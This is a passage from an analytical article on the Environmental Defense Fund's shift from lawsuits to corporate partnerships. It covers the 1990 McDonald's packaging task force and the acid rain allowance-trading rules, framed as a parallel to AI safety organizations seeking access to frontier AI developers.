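# Environmental Defense Fund's corporate partnerships and emissions trading, and their parallel in AI safety

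## How the Environmental Defense Fund turned from lawsuits to partnerships

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) is an American environmental non-profit based in New York. It began in the 1960s by suing over pesticides. Since the mid-1980s it has also worked with companies such as McDonald's and Walmart on their pollution and waste, and pressed governments to create markets in pollution permits. Supporters credit this approach with results that lawsuits alone would not have achieved. Critics think it has let polluters improve their reputations by doing little. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety organizations now deal with AI companies in a broadly similar way, and EDF's forty years of experience offer some evidence of how such relationships tend to turn out.

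EDF's work with companies is an example of an access strategy, in which a group seeks change by working with the companies that cause a harm, in return for access to their data, staff or decisions. The company also changes some of its conduct. For example, it may open its purchasing records, let outsiders question the engineers who chose a material, and accept a target at the end. The group gives expertise and credibility. Customers and regulators have reason to doubt a company's claims about its own pollution, but they may doubt them less when a known critic has worked on the problem.

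EDF advertises this expertise to companies. Its web page *About EDF+Business* offers them knowledge of science, policy and economics, and *Reimagining business for a sustainable future* promises to help turn sustainable practices into a competitive advantage. One partner listed there is the dairy company Danone, which has pledged to cut methane emissions from the farms that supply its fresh milk by 30% by 2030. In return for technical help and its name beside the pledge, EDF gets a commitment with a number and a date from a company it has no power to command. EDF says it has partnered with more than 40% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, but that figure doesn't measure the depth of the work or its results.

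A group that partners with a company offers it both expertise and credibility, and credibility is easier to lose. The group can share what it knows about methane with ten companies without losing any of that knowledge. But its good name helps a partner only as long as the public believes the group would speak up if the partner did badly, and each partnership gives the public some reason to doubt that.

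Judging EDF's record requires four more terms, which can be explained using an apartment building with a failing boiler. Tenants follow an access strategy when they sit down with the landlord, go through the repair bills and help him choose a new boiler. Outside pressure means protest, boycotts, lawsuits, bans or the threat of legislation from people who do not work with the company. Tenants apply it when they withhold rent or call the housing inspector. Co-optation occurs when a challenger gains recognition or a role from its target while its demands soften or go unmet. For example, the landlord might give the head of the tenants' association a seat on a building committee, after which the association stops complaining even though the radiators are still cold. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the partnership or policy. If the landlord had already ordered a boiler before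 the first meeting, the talks achieved very little, even if the building is warm by January.

The counterfactual is usually the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can observe the same company without its partner. The effects of access and pressure are also hard to separate. The landlord may have agreed to meet the tenants only because he feared the inspector, in which case the inspector deserves part of the credit for the result.

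### From DDT to Fred Krupp

EDF at first relied only on outside pressure. In the mid-1960s, a group of scientists on Long Island, New York, concluded that DDT, which local crews sprayed to kill mosquitoes, was harming ospreys and other birds. With a lawyer, they sued the county's mosquito commission, and in 1967 they founded EDF to bring more such cases. Suing let them make a public agency answer their scientific evidence without needing its consent. The group's unofficial motto was "Sue the bastards," according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade*.

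Lawsuits have limits, however. A court can order a company to obey a law, but a plaintiff has no case if no law covers the conduct. The foam boxes that EDF and McDonald's later addressed in a joint task force were legal in most of the country. A judge who stops a harmful practice also does not normally design its replacement, which requires someone who knows the business.

Fred Krupp, a lawyer, took charge of EDF in 1984. It was then a small organization, with a budget of $3 million, a staff of 50 and 40,000 members, according to *Fred Krupp*, a short biography published by the agricultural research network CGIAR.

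Accounts differ on why EDF then changed its strategy. Smithsonian magazine traces the change to doubts inside EDF about "command-and-control" regulation, in which officials tell polluters which equipment to install. People dislike being told what to do, and a few dissenters on the staff reasoned that a company that could profit from cleaning up would find methods no regulator would have thought of. HuffPost's *Thirty Years of Third-Stage Environmentalism*, a critical retrospective from 2016, puts more weight on politics. Environmental protection was still popular in 1986, but President Reagan's agenda had weakened political support for regulation, and a business-friendly strategy could pursue environmental goals without alienating political factions.

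Both explanations could be true at once. If EDF had discovered a general weakness in regulation, the case for working through partnerships and markets holds under any government. But if EDF was mainly adapting to a hostile administration, the case weakens whenever strict regulation becomes politically possible again. The Smithsonian account relies a good deal on the later recollections of participants, who may remember a tactical adjustment as a discovery.

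### The 1986 essay

Krupp set out the new strategy in a November 1986 *Wall Street Journal* essay. As HuffPost summarizes it, the essay divided American environmentalism into three stages. The first was the wilderness conservation of Theodore Roosevelt's time, which led to the national parks and forests. The second began with Rachel Carson, whose writing on pesticides alarmed the public in the 1960s, and it produced the federal pollution laws, science-based standards and many lawsuits. EDF was a product of that period. Krupp proposed a third stage that would make room for economic concerns and for what he called "coalitions of former enemies."

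Krupp called the new approach third-stage environmentalism. Its central claim is that the choice between economic well-being and a clean environment is often a false one, and Krupp said it would not accept "either-or" as inevitable. A power company, for example, wants to sell electricity and has no interest in sulfur dioxide as such. An environmental group with good engineers and economists might be able to show the company how to sell the same electricity with less sulfur at a tolerable cost, which would give the two something to agree on.

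This is an empirical claim, and it does not hold in every case. Some pollution is expensive to remove no matter how skilled the engineers are. A partner then has no profitable alternative to offer, and the company's only remaining reasons to cut the pollution are concern for its reputation or fear of a law.

The other half of Krupp's program was the use of economic incentives. *Third Wave Environmentalism* (Gordon 1992), an essay by a supporter at Harvard's Kennedy School, explains the idea. ("Third wave" is another name for Krupp's third stage, and critics use it too.) Under the older approach, Gordon explains, the law makes factories install technology that a central agency has chosen, such as smokestack scrubbers. Under the newer one, the government taxes emissions or makes companies buy permits for them, and each company looks for the cheapest way to cut its emissions. Gordon argues that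 polluters already use the air at a price of zero, and that people overuse whatever is free.

Gordon also notes that the US Green Party's 1991 platform rejected tradable emission permits for turning a public resource into a commodity and recognizing a "right to pollute." He replies that this right already exists, free of charge, for gases such as carbon dioxide. He also makes the political argument that committed environmentalists do not need persuading but Republicans might, and that arguments about money are more likely to persuade Republicans than moral ones. This is a sensible point about audiences, but it does not answer the Green Party's moral complaint, and Gordon does not really claim that it does.

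Gordon's third wave is mostly about prices, while Krupp's third stage includes both prices and coalitions with business. Prices and coalitions appeal to similar people but work differently. A company can refuse to join a voluntary partnership, or leave it later. Under cap and trade, the law limits total emissions and polluters trade permits within that limit. A company must comply, though it can choose how. Success or failure with one approach is therefore not evidence for or against the other. EDF's reputation rests on both, and its admirers and critics tend to treat them as the same thing.

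### Addition or replacement

Krupp anticipated the worry that cooperation would replace legal action. He wrote that the third stage was not "in any way a repudiation of the second stage." On this view, EDF would keep its lawyers and add partnerships to their work.

A company has more reason to cooperate with an environmental group when the likely alternative is a lawsuit or a new law. The group can keep using the threat of regulation as leverage as long as its partnerships don't weaken that threat. If they gradually do, the group will enter each new partnership with less bargaining power than the last, and this would be hard to notice for people working on any single partnership.

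An outside contributor to HuffPost argues that the weakening has occurred. The contributor grants that the 1990 acid rain program was cheap and effective, but argues that thirty years of promising gains for everyone taught politicians to expect them. Industry and its allies can now dismiss as old-fashioned rules that help the environment at some cost to business. The contributor also argues that people have come to treat industry's involvement as a sign of good policy, and gives the example of the dunes sagebrush lizard. A court allowed an industry-led conservation plan to substitute for the stricter requirements of the Endangered Species Act, although the plan was voluntary, unenforceable and confidential even to the federal government.

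The evidence for this is thin. The article does not connect EDF with the lizard plan, and it offers no way to separate the influence of Krupp's ideas from that of political hostility to regulation, which by the article's own account existed before he wrote. Opponents of environmental rules might have made the same case without the word "old-fashioned." Still, a review of individual partnerships would miss the kind of harm the article describes, because each partnership could do some good while the movement as a whole lost the ability to pass laws.

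Other environmental groups objected much sooner, and for simpler reasons. When EDF took its emissions trading proposal to the White House of George H. W. Bush, fellow members of the Clean Air Coalition, an alliance of advocacy groups, tried to censure it. Krupp told Smithsonian magazine that they considered it a sin both to talk to a Republican White House and to promote a heretical idea. The writers Mark Dowie and Naomi Klein later accused EDF of conceding too much to business. A group that seeks access can thus lose some of its standing among its allies before anyone knows whether the strategy has worked.

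### EDF today

EDF is now a large institution. Its audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* show operating expenses of $319.3 million and operating revenue of $436.6 million for the year to September 30, 2025. The expenses are probably the better guide to its normal size, since revenue had been $312.9 million a year earlier and the increase came mainly from contributions. Its tax return for the same year, *Form 990*, lists 1,058 employees. EDF says it has more than 3 million members in press releases such as *Trump Taps Lee Zeldin for EPA Administrator*.

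Krupp is still president, and Amanda Leland is executive director, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Our leadership team*. Leland, a marine scientist, has held the post since October 2021, and the Environmental Defense Fund (2021) announced at the time that she would report directly to Krupp. Krupp has therefore led the organization throughout the period in which one would want to test his 1986 essay, so EDF's claims of success deserve some caution. For instance, its biography of him, *Fred Krupp*, credits him with pioneering policies that cut American sulfur dioxide pollution by 90%, but to know how much of that fall the policies caused, a reader would need to know how much pollution would have fallen without them.

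The accounts also show that EDF relies little on corporate money. In the 2025 financial year, corporations gave $3.3 million, less than 1% of operating revenue, while contributions and membership brought in $351.5 million, or about 80%. EDF could lose every corporate gift with little effect on its budget, which weighs against the common suspicion that groups like it go easy on companies because companies pay them.

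Company money matters more to some EDF projects than to the organization as a whole. According to the notes to EDF's accounts, member companies of the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative, an industry body, help to fund a series of international methane studies that EDF leads. The accounts also do not show how the individual donors behind the largest source of income made their fortunes. And a group can depend on a company without taking its money. To measure leaks at a gas field, for example, EDF may need the operator's permission to enter, which no financial statement would record.

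EDF still uses outside pressure. In *Behind closed doors, Trump EPA worked with White House to help polluters*, EDF used emails it had obtained to attack the federal government for exempting industrial facilities from pollution rules. This fits Krupp's promise that partnership would add to the older methods. But this is a fairly easy case because the main target was the government. A harder test would be whether EDF is equally willing to criticize a company while working with it.

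### Why the comparison with AI arises

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An AI safety organization is a non-profit, funder or research group that works to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Many of these organizations want to test a model before its release, or to learn how the developer trained it and what safeguards it has. The developer has the model, the records and the employees who could explain them. Unless a law requires disclosure, the organization has to ask, and the developer can refuse or set conditions. EDF was in much the same position when it approached McDonald's, but it had two decades of lawsuits and a large body of federal pollution law behind it. AI safety organizations had far less of either when they began asking for access.

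## McDonald's packaging, 1987 to 1991

In the late 1980s McDonald's sold Big Macs and several other sandwiches in hinged polystyrene foam boxes called clamshells. The company had about 11,000 restaurants and 22 million customers a day, and Livesey (1999), in *McDonalds and the Environmental Defense Fund*, describes it as one of the largest single users of polystyrene in the United States. Customers often used a box only to carry a sandwich from the counter to a table. Critics made the clamshell a symbol of a throw-away society, and it became the subject of EDF's best-known corporate partnership.

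McDonald's had adopted foam partly for environmental reasons. In the 1970s people complained about the trees used for paper packaging, and Ray Kroc, the company's founder, commissioned the Stanford Research Institute to compare paper and plastic. According to a teaching case from WDI Publishing at the University of Michigan, the institute preferred plastic because foam took less energy to produce and the coating on paperboard boxes made them nearly impossible to recycle. Lattin and Lubetkin (1991), in *McDonald's Corporation*, say the switch to foam began in 1976. When protests against foam began a decade later, the company's executives already had a study supporting its use.

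### The McToxics campaign

The protests started in Vermont on August 1, 1987, when a local group called Vermonters Organized for Cleanup picketed McDonald's restaurants, in part because manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, to puff up the foam. In October the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste (CCHW), a national organization that helped local groups fight toxic waste, began coordinating a wider campaign called McToxics. Much of what is known about the campaign comes from Brian Lipsett, then a CCHW research analyst. He testified in 1994, after McDonald's had sued two British activists for libel, and EJnet, an environmental justice website, published his evidence.

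Lipsett explained that CCHW wanted the public to think about where a product came from and where it went, as well as the few minutes when people used it. Manufacturers make polystyrene from benzene, which causes cancer in humans, and the process produces hazardous waste. The used box goes to a landfill or an incinerator. McDonald's made a good target because everyone knew it and because its advertising drew attention to the box.

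The campaign turned Ronald McDonald into "Ronald McToxic," which enraged McDonald's, according to Livesey. Children were prominent in the campaign. Around Earth Day in 1989, CCHW handed out address labels for Shelby Yastrow, the McDonald's executive in charge of environmental affairs, and asked members to mail him their used foam. Lipsett said he had heard from anonymous sources that the foam was piling up in the mail room. Yastrow acknowledged receiving foam but disputed the amount.

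Local governments were passing laws against foam. Suffolk County, New York, where EDF had begun, restricted plastic food packaging in 1988. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an activist newsletter, reported that the county had to close its landfills by 1990 because they polluted groundwater, which gave it a practical reason to reduce trash. Packaging manufacturers sued to stop the law. Berkeley, California, used the Suffolk law as a model, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Berkeley Widens Ban on Foam Food Containers*, and Portland, Minneapolis and Newark also passed ordinances. Lipsett testified that Yastrow himself gave CCHW a roughly five-page list of municipalities that had banned foam packaging or were considering it.

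McDonald's could wait out pickets, but it had to obey local bans. A chain that relied on uniform packaging would then have to supply different boxes to different cities.

CCHW also tried talking to McDonald's. Lipsett said that Yastrow met CCHW representatives at a Washington hotel in 1989 and made some commitments in exchange for CCHW's agreement not to picket the opening of the chain's 10,000th restaurant. After the restaurant opened, he said, McDonald's refused to meet local activists. Lipsett is the only source for this account, and he was not neutral. If he is right, CCHW gave up its leverage before it had an enforceable agreement.

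McDonald's offered to recycle the foam instead of giving it up. In 1989 it began a trial in 450 New England restaurants, where customers sorted their trash into separate bins, and it later extended the program to about 1,000 restaurants. CCHW suspected that the program was a public relations exercise and thought it probably wouldn't work anyway.

### The dispute over the gas

CCHW and EDF had already quarreled over the foam. On August 5, 1987, four days after the Vermont pickets, McDonald's announced that its suppliers would stop using CFCs. The pickets may have affected the timing, but they probably don't explain the whole decision. Robert Langert, who managed the change for the company's packaging supplier and later became McDonald's director of environmental affairs, testified that scientific evidence against CFCs had been growing since 1985. His testimony is in *Day 008* (1994), part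 of the libel trial transcript published by McSpotlight, a website critical of McDonald's.

Suppliers replaced CFCs partly with hydrocarbons and partly with a gas called HCFC-22. Langert said HCFC-22 did 95% less damage to ozone than the CFCs it replaced, and according to McSpotlight's transcript, he described it as an interim step. The industry had called the gas CFC-22 until early 1988, and Lipsett accused the industry of renaming it to make it seem cleaner.

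EDF became involved in April 1988, when the packaging manufacturers' trade association also pledged to give up CFCs. EDF, the Natural Resources Defense Council and Friends of the Earth supported the pledge. EDF attorney Joseph Goffman predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* that it would set a powerful precedent for other industries. The environmental groups' statement is dated April 12, 1988, eight months after McDonald's own announcement, and concerned the trade association's program. Langert testified that McDonald's had nothing to do with it, according to McSpotlight. Lipsett's testimony conflates the two events, which makes EDF appear to have endorsed McDonald's announcement.

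EDF wanted to protect the ozone layer, while CCHW wanted to get rid of the box. For EDF, a 95% improvement was worth having even from a small user. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Makers of Food Containers to Drop CFCs* that foam food packaging accounted for only 1.5% to 2% of American CFC production. The precedent therefore probably mattered more than the reduction itself. Lipsett conceded that the new gas was less harmful, but it also made the box easier to defend.

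McDonald's then advertised its foam as "CFC-free" on its placemats. Environmental groups that had negotiated the industry pledge had no control over what McDonald's printed. They protested in 1989 that they had specifically refused to describe HCFC-22 as "not a CFC" because the phrase would mislead people.

### The terms of August 1990

EDF contacted McDonald's in 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mac Attack on Solid Waste*, and after about a year of talks they announced a joint task force on August 1, 1990. The two already knew each other from regional negotiations over packaging waste in the Northeast. In testimony transcribed by McSpotlight, Langert said that four people represented McDonald's and three represented EDF, and that they spent nearly all their time on the project for six months. EDF's staff also worked in the restaurants. One of them, who had a doctorate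 in molecular biology, was "a wreck" by the end of his first day of making burgers, his colleague Jackie Prince said in a talk at the University of Michigan that Kellogg covered for the university's newspaper.

Under a written agreement, EDF would take no money from McDonald's, and McDonald's could not use the partnership in its marketing without EDF's approval. EDF faced no such restriction. The agreement also let each side state its disagreements in public, continue its own advocacy and leave if the two could not agree. McDonald's had no duty to follow EDF's advice, and the two had not even promised to issue a joint report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*. At the press conference, McDonald's said it would adopt recommendations "where feasible," but it would decide for itself what was feasible.

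EDF thus had no formal power over the outcome. It could offer good ideas and say publicly if McDonald's rejected them. Krupp emphasized the threat of public criticism when he announced the partnership. He called America the world's trash king, said McDonald's was part of the problem, and added that EDF was "always ready to roll out the heavy artillery." Livesey finds this curious language for the start of a collaboration and attributes it to EDF's need to reassure its original supporters. Prince recalled that the staff worried about being accused of "sleeping with the enemy."

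The agreement also limited the task force to studying how McDonald's handled its materials and waste. Livesey points out that this left fast food's reliance on convenience and disposable goods out of the discussion.

### The last week of October 1990

In late October, less than three months into the task force's work, McDonald's told EDF that it would extend foam recycling to all its American restaurants. According to Livesey, the company had not consulted the task force. It had expanded the program to Los Angeles with some fanfare less than a month earlier. Recycling let McDonald's respond to complaints about waste while keeping a box that worked well, and Livesey suspects that its relationships with suppliers also influenced the decision.

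EDF argued against the plan by telephone and in meetings. Krupp asked Ed Rensi, the president of McDonald's American operations, to consider an alternative from the task force. Accounts differ on how hard he pushed. In WDI Publishing's case, Krupp told Rensi that he would publicly refuse to endorse the recycling program. Livesey writes that he threatened to oppose the company publicly. A hostile opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *Fed a Line, Ronald Goes Green*, says EDF threatened to condemn it. The written agreement allowed EDF to do any of these, and even the mildest would have been awkward for McDonald's, since reporters would have asked why its environmental partner did not support its main environmental program.

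The company's managers were divided, and Yastrow described the last "four or five or six days" as very intense. He told the Los Angeles Times that the deciding argument was that paper packaging would fit the restaurants' operations as well as foam did while cutting the bulk of the packages by 90%. Customers carried 60% of the packages out of the restaurant, so recycling could have dealt with only about 40% even if everyone who ate inside had used the right bin. Participation was fairly low and customers sorted their trash badly, according to a 1993 witness statement by Langert that McSpotlight also published.

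Yastrow also credited EDF with telling McDonald's how environmentalists would see the decision. He valued this because "they have a finger on the pulse there." The task force therefore gave the company a political forecast as well as technical advice.

On November 1 McDonald's announced that it would replace the clamshell with paper-based packaging. Rensi said that some scientific studies supported foam but "our customers just don't feel good about it." He did not claim that the change was better for the environment. The company also backed away from a joint press conference with EDF. Livesey considers this a public relations loss for EDF, which had hoped to present McDonald's as an environmental leader, and she suggests that Rensi's explanation let the company save face with its foam suppliers.

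Rensi's explanation doesn't quite fit what McDonald's had said in August, that its market research found no effect of environmental awareness on customers' behavior. People can dislike a box and still buy the hamburger. But if the research was right, McDonald's was protecting its reputation or guarding against future losses more than responding to a fall in sales.

EDF told its members the decision was a "major victory" but also called the new wrap an "interim step," according to GlobaLens' *McDonald's (B2)* (1995), a sequel to the Michigan teaching case. EDF scientist Richard Denison said paper unquestionably had environmental problems of its own.

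### The plan and its results

The task force published its report on April 16, 1991, with a waste reduction policy for McDonald's and 42 initiatives. According to McSpotlight's transcript, Langert testified that the group had originally meant only to recommend options, but that McDonald's had adopted the policy and the plan by the time the report appeared. According to his witness statement, the list had grown to 80 initiatives by 1993, and McDonald's had introduced more than 40 of them.

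Most of this work was out of customers' sight. Environmental Defense Fund's *McDonald's saves billions cutting waste* (2018) reports that nearly 80% of the company's waste was generated behind the counter, in food preparation and supply. The plan included brown bags made from recycled paper, smaller napkins, washable containers for shipping meat, and recycling cardboard boxes. *McDonald's Out to Cut Garbage* (1991), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, listed 14 groups of measures, eight of which were wholly or partly tests. For example, McDonald's had promised only to try reusable coffee mugs.

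In December 1999 Krupp and Jack Greenberg, the McDonald's chief executive, jointly announced the results of ten years of work. Environmental Defense Fund (1999) reported that McDonald's had eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging, recycled more than 1 million tons of cardboard and cut restaurant waste by 30%. CBSM's *McDonald's Waste Reduction Task Force*, a summary on a social marketing website, gives 2 million tons of cardboard, but EDF repeated the 1 million figure in 2018, so the higher number is probably a mistake. EDF's 1999 release names no outside auditor, and both organizations stood to gain from good results.

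A rough calculation suggests that the 30% figure is plausible. Before the changes, McDonald's American restaurants sent 2 million pounds of garbage a day to landfills and incinerators, according to the Associated Press. That is about 365,000 tons a year, or 3.65 million tons over a decade. The recycled cardboard and the eliminated packaging add up to 1.15 million tons, or 32% of that total. The true share was probably somewhat lower, because the chain grew from 8,500 American restaurants to 12,500 in the meantime.

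In the same calculation, cardboard recycling accounts for about 27 of the 32 percentage points, and all the redesigned packaging, including the sandwich wraps, accounts for about four. Measuring by weight understates the value of removing foam, which is mostly air and takes up a lot of room in a landfill. Still, the foam box that brought EDF to McDonald's accounted for only a small part of the company's later reduction in waste.

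McDonald's also fell well short of the plan it announced in 1991 to eliminate 80% or more of its restaurants' garbage. The 1999 release does not mention this public target, though perhaps nobody at EDF or McDonald's took it very seriously.

It is harder to say how much of the 30% would have happened without EDF. McDonald's had been reducing its packaging since the 1970s, and several of its changes had each saved millions of pounds a year. The 1999 release also lists more than $3 billion in purchases of products made from recycled materials. But McDonald's had already promised to spend $100 million a year on such products in April 1990, before the task force existed. Spending at that rate for a decade would account for $1 billion of the total.

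EDF can more plausibly take credit for the changes that required a review of the whole supply chain. According to Livesey, McDonald's had chosen its packaging based on quality and cost before the partnership, and the task force added environmental criteria. McDonald's also saved an estimated $6 million a year, according to EDF's 2018 account, although the "billions" in that account's title do not appear in its text. These savings support Krupp's claim that companies can sometimes clean up at a profit, but a cost-conscious company might have found some of them anyway.

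### Whether paper was better than foam

McDonald's faced criticism for the switch almost at once. Some critics thought the company had harmed the environment to please uninformed customers. They relied on life-cycle assessments, which add up a product's effects from raw materials to disposal.

The study they cited most came from Franklin Associates, a research firm in Kansas. It found that foam required 30% less energy than paperboard and produced 46% less air pollution and 42% less waterborne waste, but 29% more solid waste by volume. *Forbes* used the study in an article headlined "McDonald's caves in."

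But McDonald's had chosen a thin layered wrap instead of returning to paperboard boxes, which weighed three times as much, and Franklin had not studied the wrap. The Christian Science Monitor's *Impact Studies Rouse Debate* reported that Denison recalculated the figures for the wrap and found that it beat foam on energy, air emissions, water discharges and solid waste.

If a paperboard box requires 100 units of energy, the foam box requires 70. A wrap that weighs a third as much as the paperboard box would require about 33 if energy use falls in proportion to weight, so its low weight would give it an advantage over foam. On the same scale, air pollution would be 54 for foam and 33 for the wrap. The wrap would use less energy than foam until it weighed 70% as much as the paperboard box, so the proportional assumption can be fairly inaccurate without changing the result.

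Denison had an interest in the answer, since he had helped bring about the switch. However, McDonald's commissioned a further study from Franklin Associates in 1991, and according to Langert the firm concluded that paper wraps were better than foam, mainly because they greatly reduced the volume of packaging. McDonald's had its own reasons to want this result, but it is somewhat reassuring that the conclusion came from the firm whose earlier work foam's defenders were quoting.

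Martin Hocking, a chemist at the University of Victoria, made the best-known scientific case for foam in *Science* in 1991. *Paper Versus Polystyrene* compared two disposable cups for hot drinks, a paper cup weighing 10.1 grams and a foam cup weighing 1.5 grams. Making the paper cup took about 33 grams of wood and bark. It also took slightly more petroleum than making the foam cup, because paper mills burn fuel, and about 12 times as much steam and 36 times as much electricity. In a landfill, paper can break down into methane, a strong greenhouse gas, although Hocking noted that it often does not decompose there.

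Most of these differences arise because a paper cup needs about six times as much material as a foam cup, so Hocking multiplied the figures for paper by about six. Per ton, paper and polystyrene are much closer, and paper needs less cooling water. A cup has to stand up and hold hot liquid, while a sandwich wrap can be thin and soft, so his results do not apply to the clamshell. He did not claim they did; he concluded that foam cups deserved a more even-handed assessment than they had been getting.

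These studies could not settle the whole dispute. Hocking's comparison did not account for styrene and benzene from foam production or dioxin from paper bleaching. Franklin's total for air pollution counted pounds of emissions without weighting them by toxicity. Marjorie Franklin, the firm's president, said that assigning values to different emissions was not its job, since "we're not toxicologists." The uncertainty about landfills has also lasted. A 2011 Franklin study favored foam, but the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, notes in its release about the study, *Polystyrene Foam Cups and Plates Use Less Energy, Water Than Paper*, that results for paperboard vary considerably with assumptions about decomposition.

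The wrap was very probably less bulky than the clamshell and used less energy, but nobody established which was less toxic. EDF's advice looks sound for the choice McDonald's faced. Reusable dishes were another possibility, and Hocking thought a durable cup would probably be better than both disposable cups he studied if it lasted for enough uses. But Livesey lists reusable tableware for customers eating inside among the issues on which EDF could compromise.

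### Who deserves the credit

The grassroots groups were angry when newspapers credited EDF. *People* magazine ran a picture of Krupp on top of a giant clamshell. In *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure From Kids*, published in his activist newsletter, Montague (1990) wrote that McDonald's had brought EDF in "only at the bitter end when the jig was up." In a post, CCHW's successor organization, CHEJ (2018), recalled that children who had joined the protests resented EDF for not sharing the credit. The groups' role has since become even less recognized. EBSCO's reference article *McToxics Campaign Begins* wrongly says that EDF started the campaign.

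Lipsett testified that without McToxics, McDonald's would probably still have been using foam in the United States. As evidence he cited countries such as Germany, where the company kept foam and, he said, had faced less pressure. The comparison is reasonable, but it cannot separate CCHW's influence from EDF's, because the task force also dealt only with American operations. Montague's claim that the campaign had spread to 25 countries further weakens the comparison.

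McDonald's executives gave different explanations for the change. Rensi credited customers, while Yastrow said that EDF had "kept our feet in the fire" and made the company look for an alternative. In his witness statement, Langert attributed the change to the Franklin study that the company commissioned in 1991, but McDonald's had announced the change in November 1990. The study therefore cannot have caused the American switch, though it may have confirmed the decision or encouraged other countries to follow.

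Each of these people had a motive for the account they gave. CCHW needed to show its members that protest worked. If McDonald's had said that pickets persuaded it, it would have invited more of them, so it could more comfortably credit its customers or a scientific partner. EDF wanted to prove that its new strategy got results. The most useful evidence is therefore what people said against their own interest and what McDonald's was about to do before EDF intervened.

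There is strong evidence that outside pressure made it harder for McDonald's to keep using foam. Yastrow's own list of local bans shows that the company was tracking the threat, and Lattin and Lubetkin describe pressure from franchises as well as consumers. According to Kellogg's account of the Michigan talk, which was generally favorable to the partnership, movements such as Ronald McToxic convinced executives that they had to address solid waste. McDonald's also kept using foam where fewer people were complaining. According to CHEJ, it phased out foam cups for hot drinks in the United States only after engagement with a shareholder group in 2012, and it continued to use foam in some foreign markets until it pledged in 2018 to stop worldwide.

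However, pressure alone did not get McDonald's to switch to the paper wrap. After three years of protests, the company was preparing to recycle foam nationwide. EDF, unlike CCHW, had access to the discussions that changed this decision, and it could describe a replacement that would work in the kitchen. Without EDF, McDonald's would very likely have announced a national recycling program in November 1990.

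That program might not have lasted long. Customers sorted poorly, most of the boxes left the restaurant, and a city's foam ban would have applied whether or not McDonald's recycled. Burger King and Wendy's already wrapped their sandwiches in other materials, so the alternative was well known. EDF may therefore have ended the clamshell a few years sooner and spared the company an expensive recycling program. That would be a smaller achievement than the one described in *People*, though still useful.

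EDF's bargaining position in those last days also depended on the protesters. Its refusal to endorse recycling would have mattered little if the public had not cared about the box, and Yastrow valued EDF's reading of the environmental movement, which CCHW had helped to stir up. CCHW had done much to make McDonald's want an agreement, and EDF was the group McDonald's was willing to make one with. This is an example of a radical flank effect, in which more radical groups change a moderate group's bargaining power.

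EDF has a much stronger claim to the less famous 42 initiatives than to the end of foam packaging. CCHW had campaigned against foam and ended its campaign in November 1990, soon after McDonald's conceded. It had not asked for washable meat containers or smaller napkins, although its protests had created the opening for this work.

### The public's absence from the talks

A week after the announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Ecologists Wooed McDonald's Quietly* objected to how the decision was made, whether or not paper was better. Neither EDF's members, who numbered about 200,000, nor the public had any part in the negotiations. The writer argued that Americans had previously fought over such questions in courts and government hearings, where people could follow the arguments. Now a company and an advocacy group had settled one privately, and few consumers knew whether the winning principle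 was the right one.

The objection is partly unfair. McDonald's had always chosen its packaging, including the clamshell, in private and without public hearings. This time EDF, an outside party, was involved, and the task force published its final report. City councils that wanted to ban foam could still do so.

But EDF claimed to act for the public, which McDonald's never did. EDF's members could read the 42 initiatives in April 1991, but could not see what EDF had asked for and failed to get, or what it had decided not to ask for. A court case or a hearing would have left a record of both. Livesey had to work from press material and news reports, and regretted the lack of any account from inside the partnership. She expected later alliances to be just as hard to study. Krupp had said in 1995 that one lesson of EDF's early experience was that partners should not talk to the press.

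## How the acid rain trading program works and how it became law

While EDF was negotiating with McDonald's, it was also helping to write a federal law, the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which created the world's first large cap-and-trade program. The program limits the sulfur dioxide that American power plants may emit and lets their owners trade permits within that limit. EDF negotiated privately with the White House, but any agreement still had to pass Congress.

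Coal contains sulfur, so burning it releases sulfur dioxide. In the atmosphere the gas forms sulfuric acid, which returns to the ground in rain, snow and dust, sometimes hundreds of miles away. According to a history published by the National Academies, scientists found surprisingly acidic rain in a New Hampshire forest in 1963. After almost a decade of further research, they concluded that the acid rain was contributing to fish kills, poor forest growth and decaying buildings. *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) puts American sulfur dioxide emissions in 1980 at about 25.9 million tons, of which power plants produced 17.5 million.

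### The rules of the program

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the program. The law's stated purpose is to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from the 1980 level (EPA, *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control*, 2015).

Congress divided the program into two phases. Phase I ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units, at 110 plants in 21 eastern and midwestern states. Another 182 units joined later, according to EPA. Phase II began in 2000 and extended the program to about 3,200 units, nearly all the coal-fired plants in the continental United States. It also set a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. EPA's *Progress Report* (2019) notes that the cap reached that level only in 2010, because the law provided bonus allowances for the first ten years.

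An allowance permits a plant to emit one ton of sulfur dioxide. EPA gives most allowances to existing plants for free, using formulas described in its *Acid Rain Program SO2 Allowances Fact Sheet*. In Phase I, the standard formula gave a unit enough allowances to emit 2.5 pounds for every million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat) of fuel it burned in an average year from 1985 to 1987. In Phase II, the rate fell to 1.2 pounds. A unit that had burned 20 trillion Btu a year would get 25,000 allowances a year in Phase I and 12,000 in Phase II.

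Because the formula uses past fuel consumption, an owner cannot get more allowances by burning more coal today. An owner who closes a plant generally keeps its allowances, so the program does not discourage closing a dirty one. Units that started operating in 1996 or later get no free allowances, so their owners have to buy allowances.

Every plant must measure its emissions continuously and report them. In EPA's earlier trading experiments, officials had reviewed each trade, which made trading slow and expensive. Smithsonian magazine credits Brian McLean, a career EPA official, with proposing in the spring of 1989 that the agency drop most of this review, measure emissions rigorously, and check at the end of each year that every plant had enough allowances. *Lessons From Implementing the 1990 CAA Amendments* (Elliott, 2010), written by the agency's general counsel at the time, compares the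 system for tracking allowances to a registry of car titles, where staff record who owns a car but don't decide whether the sale was wise.

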